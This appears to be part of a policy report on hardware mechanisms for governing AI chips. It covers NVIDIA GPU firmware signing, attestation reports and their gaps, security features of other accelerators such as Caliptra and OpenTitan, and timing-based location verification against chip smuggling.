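The private half of NVIDIA's firmware-signing key never needs to be inside a GPU, because the chip only checks signatures. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Hopper's start-up exchange with FSP uses a 384-bit SHA-384 hash and an RSA signature with a key of about 3,000 bits. In RSA, the signer picks two large primes and multiplies them to get *n*. The public key consists of *n* and a number *e*, and the private key is another number, *d*. The signer pads the hash to get a number *m*, then computes the signature *σ* = *m*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The chip computes *σ*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* and checks that it equals *m*. Anyone who could split *n* into its two primes could calculate *d* and sign whatever they liked, but *n* has more than 900 decimal digits.

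A stolen signing key would do far more damage than a stolen identity key, which would let a thief impersonate one chip. A thief with the signing key can sign their own firmware for every GPU that accepts the key, including a version without a licence check.

The chip must also reject some firmware that NVIDIA signed. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that secure boot cannot guarantee that firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that NVIDIA has not revoked it. Rollback protection usually works by counting burnt fuses. If a chip has three burnt version fuses, it accepts firmware numbered 3 or higher and refuses version 2. A later update can burn a fourth fuse, and the chip will then refuse version 3 too.

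Replacing a leaked signing key works similarly. The manufacturer stores hashes of several public keys in the chip from the beginning, with a fuse for each. If the first key leaks, the manufacturer signs an update with the second, and the update burns the first key's fuse. The kernel documentation covers the signature check on Hopper but not how the GPU rejects old versions or withdrawn keys.

Both methods have limits that matter when the owner is the adversary. The number of fuses and spare keys is fixed at manufacture. More importantly, the fuse burns only if the chip runs the update. NVIDIA can revoke a certificate on its own server without the owner's help, but a GPU that never receives the new firmware will keep accepting the leaked key.

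The security processor runs only firmware signed with NVIDIA's key, so it could verify licences signed with an authoriser's own key only if NVIDIA signed firmware containing the public half of that key. A government would therefore need NVIDIA's cooperation, voluntary or compelled, or some arrangement to share control of NVIDIA's signing key.

### Where a chip can keep a record

Fuses are good for storing values that should change in only one direction, such as the lowest allowed firmware version, because they are inside the chip and software cannot restore a burnt one. But they take up space, and each can record only one change.

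Settings that change back and forth need rewritable memory. For example, InfoROM holds FSP's persistent settings, and the EEPROM, a small memory chip, holds the H100's confidential-mode setting.

A usage meter needs a stored value that can change often but never return to an earlier value. Suppose a licence allows 1,000 hours of work and the GPU stores the remaining hours in an EEPROM on the board. The owner could copy the memory's contents on the first day, use up the 1,000 hours, write the copy back and start again. Encrypting or signing the record would not help, because the old copy is also genuine.

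The chip could detect an old copy if it burnt a fuse every time it saved the count and included the number of burnt fuses in the record. If it saved the count hourly, it would burn 43,800 fuses in five years, probably far more than a designer would set aside. Burning one a month would use only 60 fuses in five years and would stop the owner from reusing an earlier month's licence, but the owner could still restore an older count from the same month as often as they wanted. A reliable meter therefore needs either rewritable memory that the owner cannot reach or a counter that can only go up and can count many thousands of steps.

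### When the algorithms grow old

Data-centre GPUs can stay in use for years, and the mathematical protection of their keys may weaken in that time. Quantum computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could factor RSA's *n* or calculate an elliptic-curve private key from the public one. Nobody is known to have built one that large. Cryptographers have developed replacements, called post-quantum algorithms, that should resist both kinds of computer. The main US standards are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys.

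Governments were already planning to switch to post-quantum cryptography. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells US agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move immediately. It announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use (NSA, 2026). British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster move (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

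The NSA did not name the weakened algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from its recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory tells organisations to look for any use of curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are larger, and it accepts 3,000-bit RSA or P-384 as the baseline for roots of trust during updates. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) instead connects the advisory with new research by Anthropic on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Valsorda's explanation is more convincing, since the NSA is telling people to adopt those two algorithms. US officials said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

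This is moderately good news for existing GPUs. Hopper's firmware check uses RSA of a size that the NSA accepts for now. The H100's identity key is an elliptic-curve key, and NVIDIA lists the P-384 curve for several parts of its switch systems. If the GPU uses the same curve, its identity key is also acceptable for now. But Valsorda regards both algorithms as stopgaps, because attacks improve and quantum computers are still coming.

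NVIDIA could probably move session keys to a new algorithm by updating the driver and the GSP's firmware. It could perhaps do the same for attestation keys, although the old identity key would still have to certify them. It cannot change the identity key in the fuses or the code in read-only memory that checks the first firmware. Spare signing keys do not help if they all use the broken algorithm. The NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition".

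The most urgent danger for a tenant is that someone records encrypted data today and decrypts it later. Usage control is at risk only once an attack works, but the risk is then severe. Any owner can read the public keys in the drivers and certificates. An attacker who could calculate the private keys from these could, without opening a single chip, sign their own firmware for a whole model of GPU, or impersonate any chip whose certificate they had seen and report a false location for it. At first, probably only a state or a very rich company could afford the attack, but once it had calculated a signing key, it could share the forged firmware with anyone.

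New chips could avoid the problem by checking a post-quantum signature from the first step, alone or together with an RSA signature. Post-quantum signatures take more space: one in the largest version of ML-DSA is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA. The NSA therefore advises buyers to check that equipment has enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, which gives chip designers a commercial reason to add them.

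The NSA recommends replacing equipment already in use where necessary. That works for an agency that wants to protect itself, but an owner who wants to escape a usage control would rather keep a GPU whose signatures they can forge.

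## What does GPU attestation prove, and what does it leave out?

For a tenant or a regulator, the most useful thing that a GPU signs with its keys is its attestation report.

### From request to verdict

The hospital that wants to rent an H100 can run the verifier, the program that requests and checks this report, inside its own virtual machine on the rented server. Gu and colleagues traced the whole exchange on an H100.

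The verifier first checks the GPU's certificate chain, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. It then gives the GPU a nonce of 32 random bytes. The GPU includes the nonce in a report, signs the report with its attestation key, and returns it.

The attestation report contains 64 measurement records. Each record gives the measurement's type and size, then the measurement itself, a hash of one component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU's board.

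The verifier cannot tell from a hash alone whether the firmware is acceptable. It needs a reference integrity manifest, the manufacturer's signed list of the measurements that approved firmware should produce. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service, the company generates these lists when it builds each driver and VBIOS. The measurements cover the hardware configuration, the VBIOS, the state of the hardware at start-up and during operation, and the microcode, small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU. Anyone can download the manifests, as IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* explains. One is named NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, after the H100's chip design and the driver version.

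The verifier downloads one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks NVIDIA's signature on each, and makes sure that they don't both set a value for the same record. Then it compares the values. Here is an invented example with two records, in which each hash has 8 hexadecimal digits instead of the real 96:

| Record | Value in the GPU's report | Values the manifest allows | Result |
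|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7c1e90d4 | 7c1e90d4 | Match |
| 22 | b2046fa8 | 51fa33e7 or 0d9c7b12 | Mismatch |

A mismatch in record 22 makes the GPU fail attestation, even if all its other records match. The verifier can report which record didn't match but not why, so it can't distinguish a harmless setting from a malicious program.

In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, a Google Cloud customer, lripoll96 (2026), reported that an H100 failed attestation after its virtual machine rebooted on 19 February 2026, and again after a reboot on 2 March. Measurement record 9 had the same wrong value both times, while the checks on the signature, nonce, certificates and versions all passed. More reboots didn't fix the failure, but fully stopping the virtual machine and starting it again did. This suggests a technical fault rather than an attack, but the customer had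 to ask NVIDIA what record 9 measures.

NVIDIA has documented another harmless cause of failed attestation. The company repairs some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that permanently turn off faulty memory channels, and the repair changes the measurements. With a driver older than version 550.127.05, a repaired GPU can fail attestation even though nobody has tampered with it. A regulator that treated every failed report as evidence of tampering would therefore accuse some honest owners.

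### Where the check can run

The hospital can run a local verifier or use NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which runs in the cloud. A local verifier still normally needs two of NVIDIA's online services, one for the manifests and one for certificate revocation. With NRAS, the hospital sends the GPU's report and certificates to NVIDIA, which does the comparison and returns a signed token containing the verdict. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS, the service runs in an attested enclave. NVIDIA recommends NRAS as the primary method and warns that a local verifier may have outdated revocation data or may have been compromised.

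That second risk is much greater in governance, because the owner could alter a local verifier to approve anything. A regulator should therefore not accept a local verifier's result. The regulator could instead ask for an NRAS token, which the owner cannot forge, or for the GPU's original signed report, which it could check on its own computers against NVIDIA's public manifests. A regulator that checked the report would not have to rely on NVIDIA's result each time, although NVIDIA's manifests would still determine which firmware passes.

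GPU attestation also leaves out much of the software on the server. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's driver. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the server's main processor. This is a serious gap for the hospital, because the driver holds the keys to its encrypted session. The hospital has to check the driver separately, through the main processor's attestation.

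Combined attestation covers both the CPU and the GPU. Intel Trust Authority, an online service for servers with Intel CPUs, is one example. According to Intel (2026), software on the server collects the GPU's report and the CPU's signed evidence about the protected virtual machine. Intel checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's attestation service (NRAS), and puts NVIDIA's result inside its own signed token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and a long delay can make the nonce expire. Intel can use a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier instead, but this still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data.

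NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system for sites without an internet connection. Customers run it on their own premises, and it stores copies of the manifests and revocation data.

| Method | Who checks the GPU's report | What it needs from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Local verifier | The user | Manifests and revocation data, normally online |
| NRAS | NVIDIA | The whole service |
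| Trust Outpost | The user | Stored manifests and revocation data |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA, or Intel with NVIDIA's software | NRAS, or manifests and revocation data |

All four methods depend on NVIDIA's root certificate and its list of approved firmware. Customers also need an agreement with NVIDIA to use Trust Outpost, and the terms for the research version of its cloud services allow testing, development and research but not production use. A government that wanted to attest thousands of chips would therefore need a contract with NVIDIA or a law requiring it to cooperate.

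### What a valid report supports

If every check passes, the hospital can be fairly confident that it has reached a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The verdict gives the GPU's model and a unique identifier, backed by the certificate for the key in its fuses. The identification would be wrong only if someone had extracted the chip's keys, broken the signature algorithm or obtained a false certificate.

The report is also good evidence that the GPU loaded firmware approved by NVIDIA, which could be valuable for governance. If NVIDIA built a licence check into a particular firmware version, a matching measurement would show that the GPU had loaded that version. But the measurement is a hash, and nobody can work out from a hash what the firmware does. A regulator would still need some assurance from NVIDIA, or from an independent review of the code, that the licence check worked.

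A pass should also rule out DevTools, an NVIDIA mode for software developers that imitates confidential computing with the protections turned off. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), GPUs in this mode fail attestation. The verdict has a field for whether debugging is on, but none that names the confidential mode, so the mode presumably affects the measured configuration instead.

Finally, the nonce shows that the report is fresh, but the GPU could change soon afterwards. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a standard format for combined attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It treats a result as describing only the moment when the evidence was collected, and assumes that the system will block later changes, such as plugging in another GPU. The hospital has some extra protection, because resetting the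 GPU would destroy the session keys and break the connection. A regulator who only receives a report has no such connection, so the owner could reset the GPU and load older firmware an hour later without the regulator finding out until the next report.

### What the report leaves out

The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields for each GPU. Most record whether a particular check passed, and the rest give details such as the model, identifier and firmware versions. These fields are enough for the hospital to decide whether to send its data, but they omit most of what a regulator would want to know.

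The attestation verdict has no field for the GPU's location. NVIDIA does collect internet addresses when people use its attestation services, and an address can suggest a rough location. But the GPU doesn't sign the address, which belongs to whichever computer contacted NVIDIA. That computer could be a relay in another country or, in combined attestation, one of Intel's servers.

To find out who owns a GPU, a regulator could look up its identifier in a register of owners. The attestation report would confirm which chip produced it, but not whether the register was up to date. If the registered owner had sold the chip and the buyer forwarded the regulator's requests to it, the reports would look the same as before.

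The attestation report doesn't include a running total of the GPU's work. An H100 that has spent a year training AI models and a new one with the same firmware and configuration should both produce measurements that match the same approved values. Their reports would have to differ only in details such as the identifier, nonce and signature.

The measurements cover the GPU's firmware and microcode, not the programs that users run on it. A GPU could produce the same valid report whether it is training a language model, simulating the weather or doing nothing. Combined attestation can help identify the software in the virtual machine, but that evidence comes from the server's main processor.

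**Other chips.** Valid reports from eight GPUs show that those eight exist, but the owner could have more and never request reports from them. One optional field lists a GPU's physical connections to NVIDIA's network switches, which could help a verifier work out which GPUs are wired together, but not who controls them. Nertney and Gilson also raise the relay problem, in which a genuine answer comes from a chip in a different machine.

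A regulator could fill some of these gaps by combining attestation with inspections, sales records or timing measurements. The signed identifier would help link this evidence to a particular chip.

### GPUs outside confidential mode

NVIDIA originally built GPU attestation for confidential computing, but many owners don't need confidential mode, for instance because they run only their own programs. NVIDIA now supports attestation for some GPUs that are not in confidential mode through Corelib, a software library that communicates directly with the GPU's firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib, the library collects the same main kinds of evidence: a report with a nonce, firmware measurements and certificates. A valid report shows that the firmware is genuine, but the GPU's memory does not become an enclave, so nobody's data is protected from the operator.

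Corelib also requires administrator access to the server, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*. So an outside party needs the operator to run Corelib or grant that access. The operator cannot forge the GPU's signature, but can choose which GPUs to attest and when.

Support depends on the generation:

| Generation | Attestation for confidential computing | Attestation of ordinary GPUs |
|---|---|---|
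| Ampere | Early proof of concept | Not supported |
| Hopper | Supported | Not supported by Corelib |
| Blackwell | Supported | Supported |
| Rubin | Supported | Supported by Fleet Intelligence |

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, can monitor Hopper GPUs but can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The Ampere entry refers to Ampere Protected Memory and comes from a short answer in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*.

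The gap for Hopper matters because any scheme for chips already in use would have to include the H100. An inspector could ask the owner to switch an H100 into confidential mode, collect a report and switch it back. This would require two resets and a server whose main processor supports confidential virtual machines. The report would identify the chip, but the owner could load different firmware after the second reset. On boards with an external root-of-trust chip, that chip can report on the contents of flash memory without confidential mode, though not on the firmware the driver supplies later. NVIDIA might be able to extend ordinary attestation to Hopper with new software, but has not announced plans to do so.

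### Why a failed check doesn't stop the chip

Attestation gives someone information to base a decision on. The closest thing to an automatic barrier is the "ready" setting, which a GPU in confidential mode needs before it can run ordinary programs. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, the driver enforces this requirement.

The GPU doesn't turn the setting on by itself after a successful check. In the documentation for its current attestation software, NVIDIA tells the user, or the system that manages the servers, to turn it on with a separate command. An owner who controls the virtual machine can apparently enter this command after a failed check too. The owner might also be able to remove the barrier from the driver, since GPU attestation doesn't measure the driver.

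A GPU can fail attestation and still run programs. This happens in DevTools mode, where the "ready" setting that lets the GPU run programs is already on. Outside confidential mode, NVIDIA's software does not require the setting. Fleet Intelligence checks GPUs daily or on request and shows the results to the customer, but the program it installs on each server cannot change the server's configuration.

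Attestation affects an owner's behaviour only when somebody can withhold something the owner wants. For example, an AI company can refuse to release the decryption key for its model until the GPU passes. A regulator could make regular attestation reports a condition for buying more chips. This would put pressure on a cloud company that plans to expand, but little on an owner who already has enough chips and uses them for its own models and data. If that owner stops sending reports, the regulator cannot tell from that alone whether the GPUs are broken, switched off, sold or still running.

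## What do other accelerators and open designs offer?

An owner who disliked a usage control on NVIDIA's GPUs could look for another AI accelerator, a chip that speeds up AI work. AMD sells Instinct GPUs, Intel sells Gaudi and Huawei sells Ascend. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU (tensor processing unit) and Trainium, and until recently only rented them out.

### What each maker documents

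AMD's security features come closest to NVIDIA's. For its MI350 series, AMD lists secure boot, secure updates, and identity and attestation based on DICE, an industry standard for deriving a device's keys in much the same way as the H100 derives its attestation key. The MI455X, introduced in 2026, has an on-chip root of trust, according to AMD's white paper. Like the H100, it supports the SPDM standard for authenticating devices. It can also extend a tenant's enclave across several GPUs, with optional encryption of the traffic between them.

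The white paper is mainly about performance and covers the root of trust in only a few sentences. It names the features without explaining which firmware the GPU measures or how the GPU refuses old versions. A regulator could reasonably expect an MI455X to prove its identity, but would need much more information from AMD before relying on the other features.

Google protects its TPUs with Titan, which Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes as a low-power microcontroller for servers, network equipment and other data-centre hardware. Titan sits between the flash memory that holds a machine's start-up firmware and the components that run it. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google extended this security system to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation. Private AI Compute processes data from people's phones on Google's servers. Its "hardened TPU platform" is meant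 to protect data about as well as an enclave, and even administrators cannot open a command line on it.

The platform supports attestation, but only Google's systems check the results. They compare each machine's software with Google's internal reference values and give the machine a key if it passes. Cloud customers who want confidential computing on an accelerator seem to get NVIDIA hardware instead. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), which announced Google Cloud's new confidential products, names only NVIDIA GPUs as accelerators. Apple's private AI service on Google Cloud also uses NVIDIA GPUs, together with Titan.

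Amazon's cloud division, AWS, puts its root of trust in the server. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists three main components of Nitro: cards that handle storage and networking, a minimal program for running virtual machines, and a Nitro Security Chip that guards the firmware. AWS offers attestation for its rented servers, "including instances with AI chips and GPUs" (AWS, 2025), but this verifies the software on the server, not the accelerator.

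According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the signed document lists hashes of such things as the start-up program and its settings, and no entry is specifically for an accelerator. The first two entries, which would normally describe the earliest start-up code, always hold constant values so that AWS can update that code safely. Customers can therefore verify the software they chose, but not the AWS code that ran before it.

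In 2024, AWS planned to offer an encrypted path for customers' data into the Trainium2 accelerator. Such a path would presumably need a key inside the accelerator, but AWS's descriptions of Nitro don't mention a root of trust there.

The table covers the accelerators themselves and, where the protection is elsewhere, the machine around them.

| Accelerator | Root of trust | Secure boot | Device identity | Attestation | Confidential computing |
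|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct | On the chip (MI455X) | Yes (MI350 series) | DICE (MI350 series) | Yes | Yes (MI455X) |
| Google TPU | Titan, a separate chip | For the whole machine | Key bound to Titan | Checked by Google | Hardened platform for Google's service |
| Amazon Trainium | Nitro, in the server | For the server | Undocumented for the accelerator | Covers server software | Nitro isolation; undocumented inside the accelerator |
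| Intel Gaudi | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Huawei Ascend | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Gaudi and Ascend may well have some of the features marked "Unclear". Intel's attestation service doesn't settle the question for Gaudi, because it checks evidence only from Intel's CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Anyone writing a rule that covered Gaudi or Ascend would first have to get this information from the makers.

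### What happens when the accelerator moves

A regulator might register a server with eight accelerators, and the owner might later move them to another building. If each accelerator has its own key on the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, the key moves with it. The regulator can then recognise the accelerator in any machine that lets it respond to an identity check.

A key in a separate chip on the accelerator's board stays with the accelerator only while the board is intact. A skilled owner could move the accelerator to a new board and leave the registered key behind. The connection between the two chips is also exposed to tampering. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) warns that an attacker can get past an external root of trust by tampering with the fairly slow connection that carries the firmware. A root of trust inside the accelerator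 is harder to attack this way, which is one reason Google also wants one in each large chip.

A key in the host server stays behind when the accelerators are moved. The old server could keep producing valid reports about its own software after the owner removed every accelerator, and the new server might have no security chip that the regulator recognises. An inventory check inside the old server could reveal the missing accelerators, but only if the signed report included the result.

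This becomes a weakness once somebody else owns the machine. It matters little while Amazon keeps Trainium in its own data centres, because customers never touch the hardware and Amazon knows which accelerators are in which server.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Two open projects offer roots of trust that any company can build. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that designers include in a larger chip, such as a CPU or an accelerator. OpenTitan began as a design for a standalone security chip. Both have a small processor, start-up code in read-only memory, and circuits for hashes and signatures. The standalone OpenTitan chip also has its own flash memory and alarm circuits that respond to signs of interference.

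AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, a group in which data-centre companies share hardware designs. Google announced OpenTitan in 2019 with several partners and lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge, England, that runs the project.

Google Cloud lists OpenTitan as one of the projects behind its Titan chips. It also says Caliptra protects firmware on "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", but doesn't specify which TPU generations contain it. A company's support for Caliptra is weak evidence that any particular product uses it. AMD doesn't name the design of the MI455X's root of trust, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start from FSP.

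The two projects deal with ownership more explicitly than NVIDIA's public documents do. The Caliptra block runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and the owner, typically a cloud company, can require its own signature as well.

Requiring both the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures on firmware protects a cloud company if the manufacturer makes a mistake or loses its signing key, but it could hinder usage control. If a government ordered the manufacturer to add a licence check to Caliptra's firmware, the owner could refuse to sign the new version. The manufacturer might still be able to put the check in firmware for another part of the chip. Two signatures would help a regulator only if the regulator held one of the keys and the owner could not replace it.

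Caliptra also gives each chip two long-term identities. The first comes from a secret set at the factory. The second adds random data that the owner can burn into fuses later, so someone who stole the factory secret couldn't work out the second identity. A register of chips would need to use the factory identity, because the owner can change the second.

OpenTitan distinguishes the silicon creator, which makes and certifies the chip, from the silicon owner, whose software runs on it. The creator signs the first replaceable firmware, and the owner signs what runs afterwards. To sell the chip, the current owner signs a command releasing it, and the chip then accepts the buyer's keys. The secrets that depend on the owner also change, so the buyer can't recover the seller's protected data.

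An OpenTitan chip can therefore hold a record of whose keys it currently accepts, which would be useful to a regulator because an H100's attestation report has no field for the owner. But the record is accurate only if people update it honestly. A seller who wanted to hide a sale could skip the chip's ownership transfer and give the buyer the old private keys.

### What an outsider can check

Open firmware would let a regulator check what an approved version does instead of relying on the manufacturer's description. The regulator could read the source code, look for ways around a licence check, and compile its own copy. If the manufacturer has published exact build instructions, that copy should be byte-for-byte identical to the official file, and its hash should match the measurement in the chip's attestation report.

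Open circuit designs allow similar checks before manufacture. Independent engineers can simulate the circuits, test how they respond to faulty signatures, and look for ways to read a secret key.

Software can come with even stronger evidence. Wilson reports that AWS has 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof for the Nitro software that isolates virtual machines from each other. Such a proof rules out whole classes of error, but a customer still needs reason to believe that a particular server is running the proven software and that its hardware behaves as expected.

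Publishing a design does not prove that the finished chip matches it. The factory could have added a circuit or kept copies of the secret keys. Specialists can take a few chips apart and compare them with the design, but this destroys those chips and leaves the others unexamined. Caliptra's open design also covers only a small part of an accelerator that uses it. The manufacturer normally keeps the rest secret, including the connections that determine whether the arithmetic units can run without Caliptra's approval.

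Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about Google's TPUs in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Google hired their employer, the security company NCC Group, to review the service, and they spent 100 person-days on it. They found good protection against a dishonest Google employee. But whoever designs and builds an accelerator can always add a hidden channel to extract data, so users have to trust Google as a company. A licence check has the same problem, because a manufacturer could build in a secret way to turn it off.

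### Could other makers comply with a rule based on NVIDIA's features?

If a rule required an FSP or a pass from NVIDIA's attestation service, no other company could comply without NVIDIA's help. A rule that described functions would be more practical. For example, it could require a unique key on the accelerator's die, a signed report of the firmware it loaded, and protection against rolling that firmware back to an old version.

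AMD could probably meet most of such a rule's requirements with the MI455X, although it would have to show how its rollback protection works. SPDM would give AMD and NVIDIA a common way to exchange certificates and measurements, but each company has its own certificates and list of approved firmware, so a regulator would still need separate arrangements with each. Metering and licensing would be new work for both companies.

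Google and Amazon would have more trouble meeting the requirement for a key on the die. A TPU that contained Caliptra might meet it, but Google's published attestation system relies on Titan. Amazon would have to show that its Trainium accelerator has a suitable key, or add one to a future design.

When a company only rents out its accelerators, there may be less need for a control inside them. The company already controls access to its data centres, knows which customer is using each machine, and can stop a customer's work through ordinary software. But a rule triggered by selling or exporting an accelerator wouldn't apply, because the company keeps the accelerator. The regulator would have to put duties on the company instead.

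It would then need a way to check what the company reports. If Google rents out an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA's key signs the attestation, so Google can't forge it. But Google designs, owns and verifies its TPUs itself. Anderson and colleagues point out that Google as an organisation could make its central system issue false approvals to modified servers. An independent verifier would help, and Lugani and Narjala report that Intel can now check the environment for one of Google Cloud's confidential services. Google also plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence for Private AI Compute. Neither step would remove the need to trust Google's hardware.

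Google and Amazon are both moving beyond renting out their chips. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, though it keeps most of them for itself. Some now run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Amazon plans to start shipping Trainium systems to customers in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The article cites an estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3, against about $53,000 for a comparable NVIDIA product. A rule that covered only NVIDIA would give buyers a reason to switch beyond the lower price.

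Amazon could ship those systems with Nitro hardware inside, and its current form of attestation would then keep working as long as the accelerators stayed in their original servers. Adding a key to the die would take longer if Trainium doesn't already have one. TechSpot expects Trainium4 within months, so the chip's design is presumably finished, and a new requirement would probably have to wait for the following generation.

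## Can existing modules show where a chip is?

A GPU's attestation report has no field for location, but a server in a known place can calculate the GPU's maximum possible distance by timing its signed reply. Engineers call this ping-based location verification, after the ping, a short message used to measure how quickly a machine responds.

### Timing a signed reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in April 2024, calls the servers in known places landmarks. A check with landmarks could work like this:

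1. Before export, an official or the manufacturer records the chip's public key and the place where the buyer intends to use it.
2. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
3. The chip's security processor signs the nonce, and the machine around the chip sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the recorded key.
5. The landmark converts the time into a distance and draws a circle of that radius around itself. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

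The radius depends on how fast the signals travel. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds gives

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

and every extra millisecond adds another 100 km. The limit of 1,500 km, based on light's speed in a vacuum, is safer if the owner might have a radio link, since radio signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed.

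A circle this large can still be useful. If a GPU that should be in Singapore replies to a landmark there within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of that landmark, and China's southern coast is roughly 2,000 km away. IAPS calls this the anti-smuggling problem, where the regulator wants to know only that the chip is not in a restricted country. Finding a chip that could be anywhere is much harder, and IAPS left several parts of that problem unsolved.

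Nearby borders also make the task harder. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China.

### Why delay works in only one direction

An owner can enlarge the circle by delaying the reply, but cannot make it too small by replying early, because the chip cannot sign a nonce before receiving it.

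Suppose a smuggler moves a registered GPU from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves an ordinary computer in the old building to answer the landmark. The computer doesn't have the GPU's key, so it has to forward each nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. This adds at least 25 milliseconds at fibre speed, which makes the reply too slow to confirm the registered location.

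A regulator could not tell whether a slow reply came from a smuggled chip, a congested network or an owner who added delay on purpose. It would therefore have to put the burden of proof on the owner by treating a chip as unverified until a fast enough reply arrives. Honest owners can try again when the network is quieter, since a single fast reply is enough. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delay would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could itself prompt an investigation.

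IAPS also warns about dark fibre, which is optical cable that nobody else is using. Internet traffic normally takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so its effective speed is well below the physical limit of 200,000 km/s. If a landmark operator allowed for this by assuming 100,000 km/s, a 10-millisecond reply would place the chip within 500 km of the landmark. But an owner with a straight private cable could reply just as quickly from almost 1,000 km away. Assuming a lower speed gives a more precise estimate when owners are honest but makes cheating easier, so a governance scheme should probably use the physical limit.

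### What determines the accuracy

The landmark's timer also runs while the GPU signs the nonce. If signing takes 3 milliseconds, it adds 300 km to the radius. The landmark could subtract the normal signing time, but then an owner who made the chip sign faster could move it farther away undetected. It would be better to move signing out of the timed step. The chip and the landmark can first agree on a secret. The chip then answers the timed nonce with a quick hash of the nonce and the secret, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards. This works only if the secret stays inside the chip.

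The distance to the nearest landmark usually matters even more. If the nearest landmark is 300 km away, even an instant signature cannot reduce its circle below 300 km, although circles from several directions can overlap in a smaller area. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how well network timing could locate machines with rented GPUs. They checked each machine's claimed location and 11 false ones:

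| Machine | Landmarks that gave usable times | Radius of the smallest circle | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| Server with a V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| Server with a B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

In the Sofia test, the timings could not rule out Reykjavik without other evidence, such as which company ran the network. The two later tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. For the B200, the nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, and the combined timings placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. For the V100, they placed it within 270 km.

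These results are encouraging for countries with many landmarks nearby, but the timed replies came from the servers' network connections and no GPU signed them. A signed reply would take longer. In the B200 test, one landmark device reported a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong, and the researchers had to discard it. A regulator would need landmarks whose positions it could trust.

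IAPS estimates that timing methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and a scheme aimed at a few smuggling routes would need fewer. The operator could rent most of them from cloud companies.

### CSET's assessment

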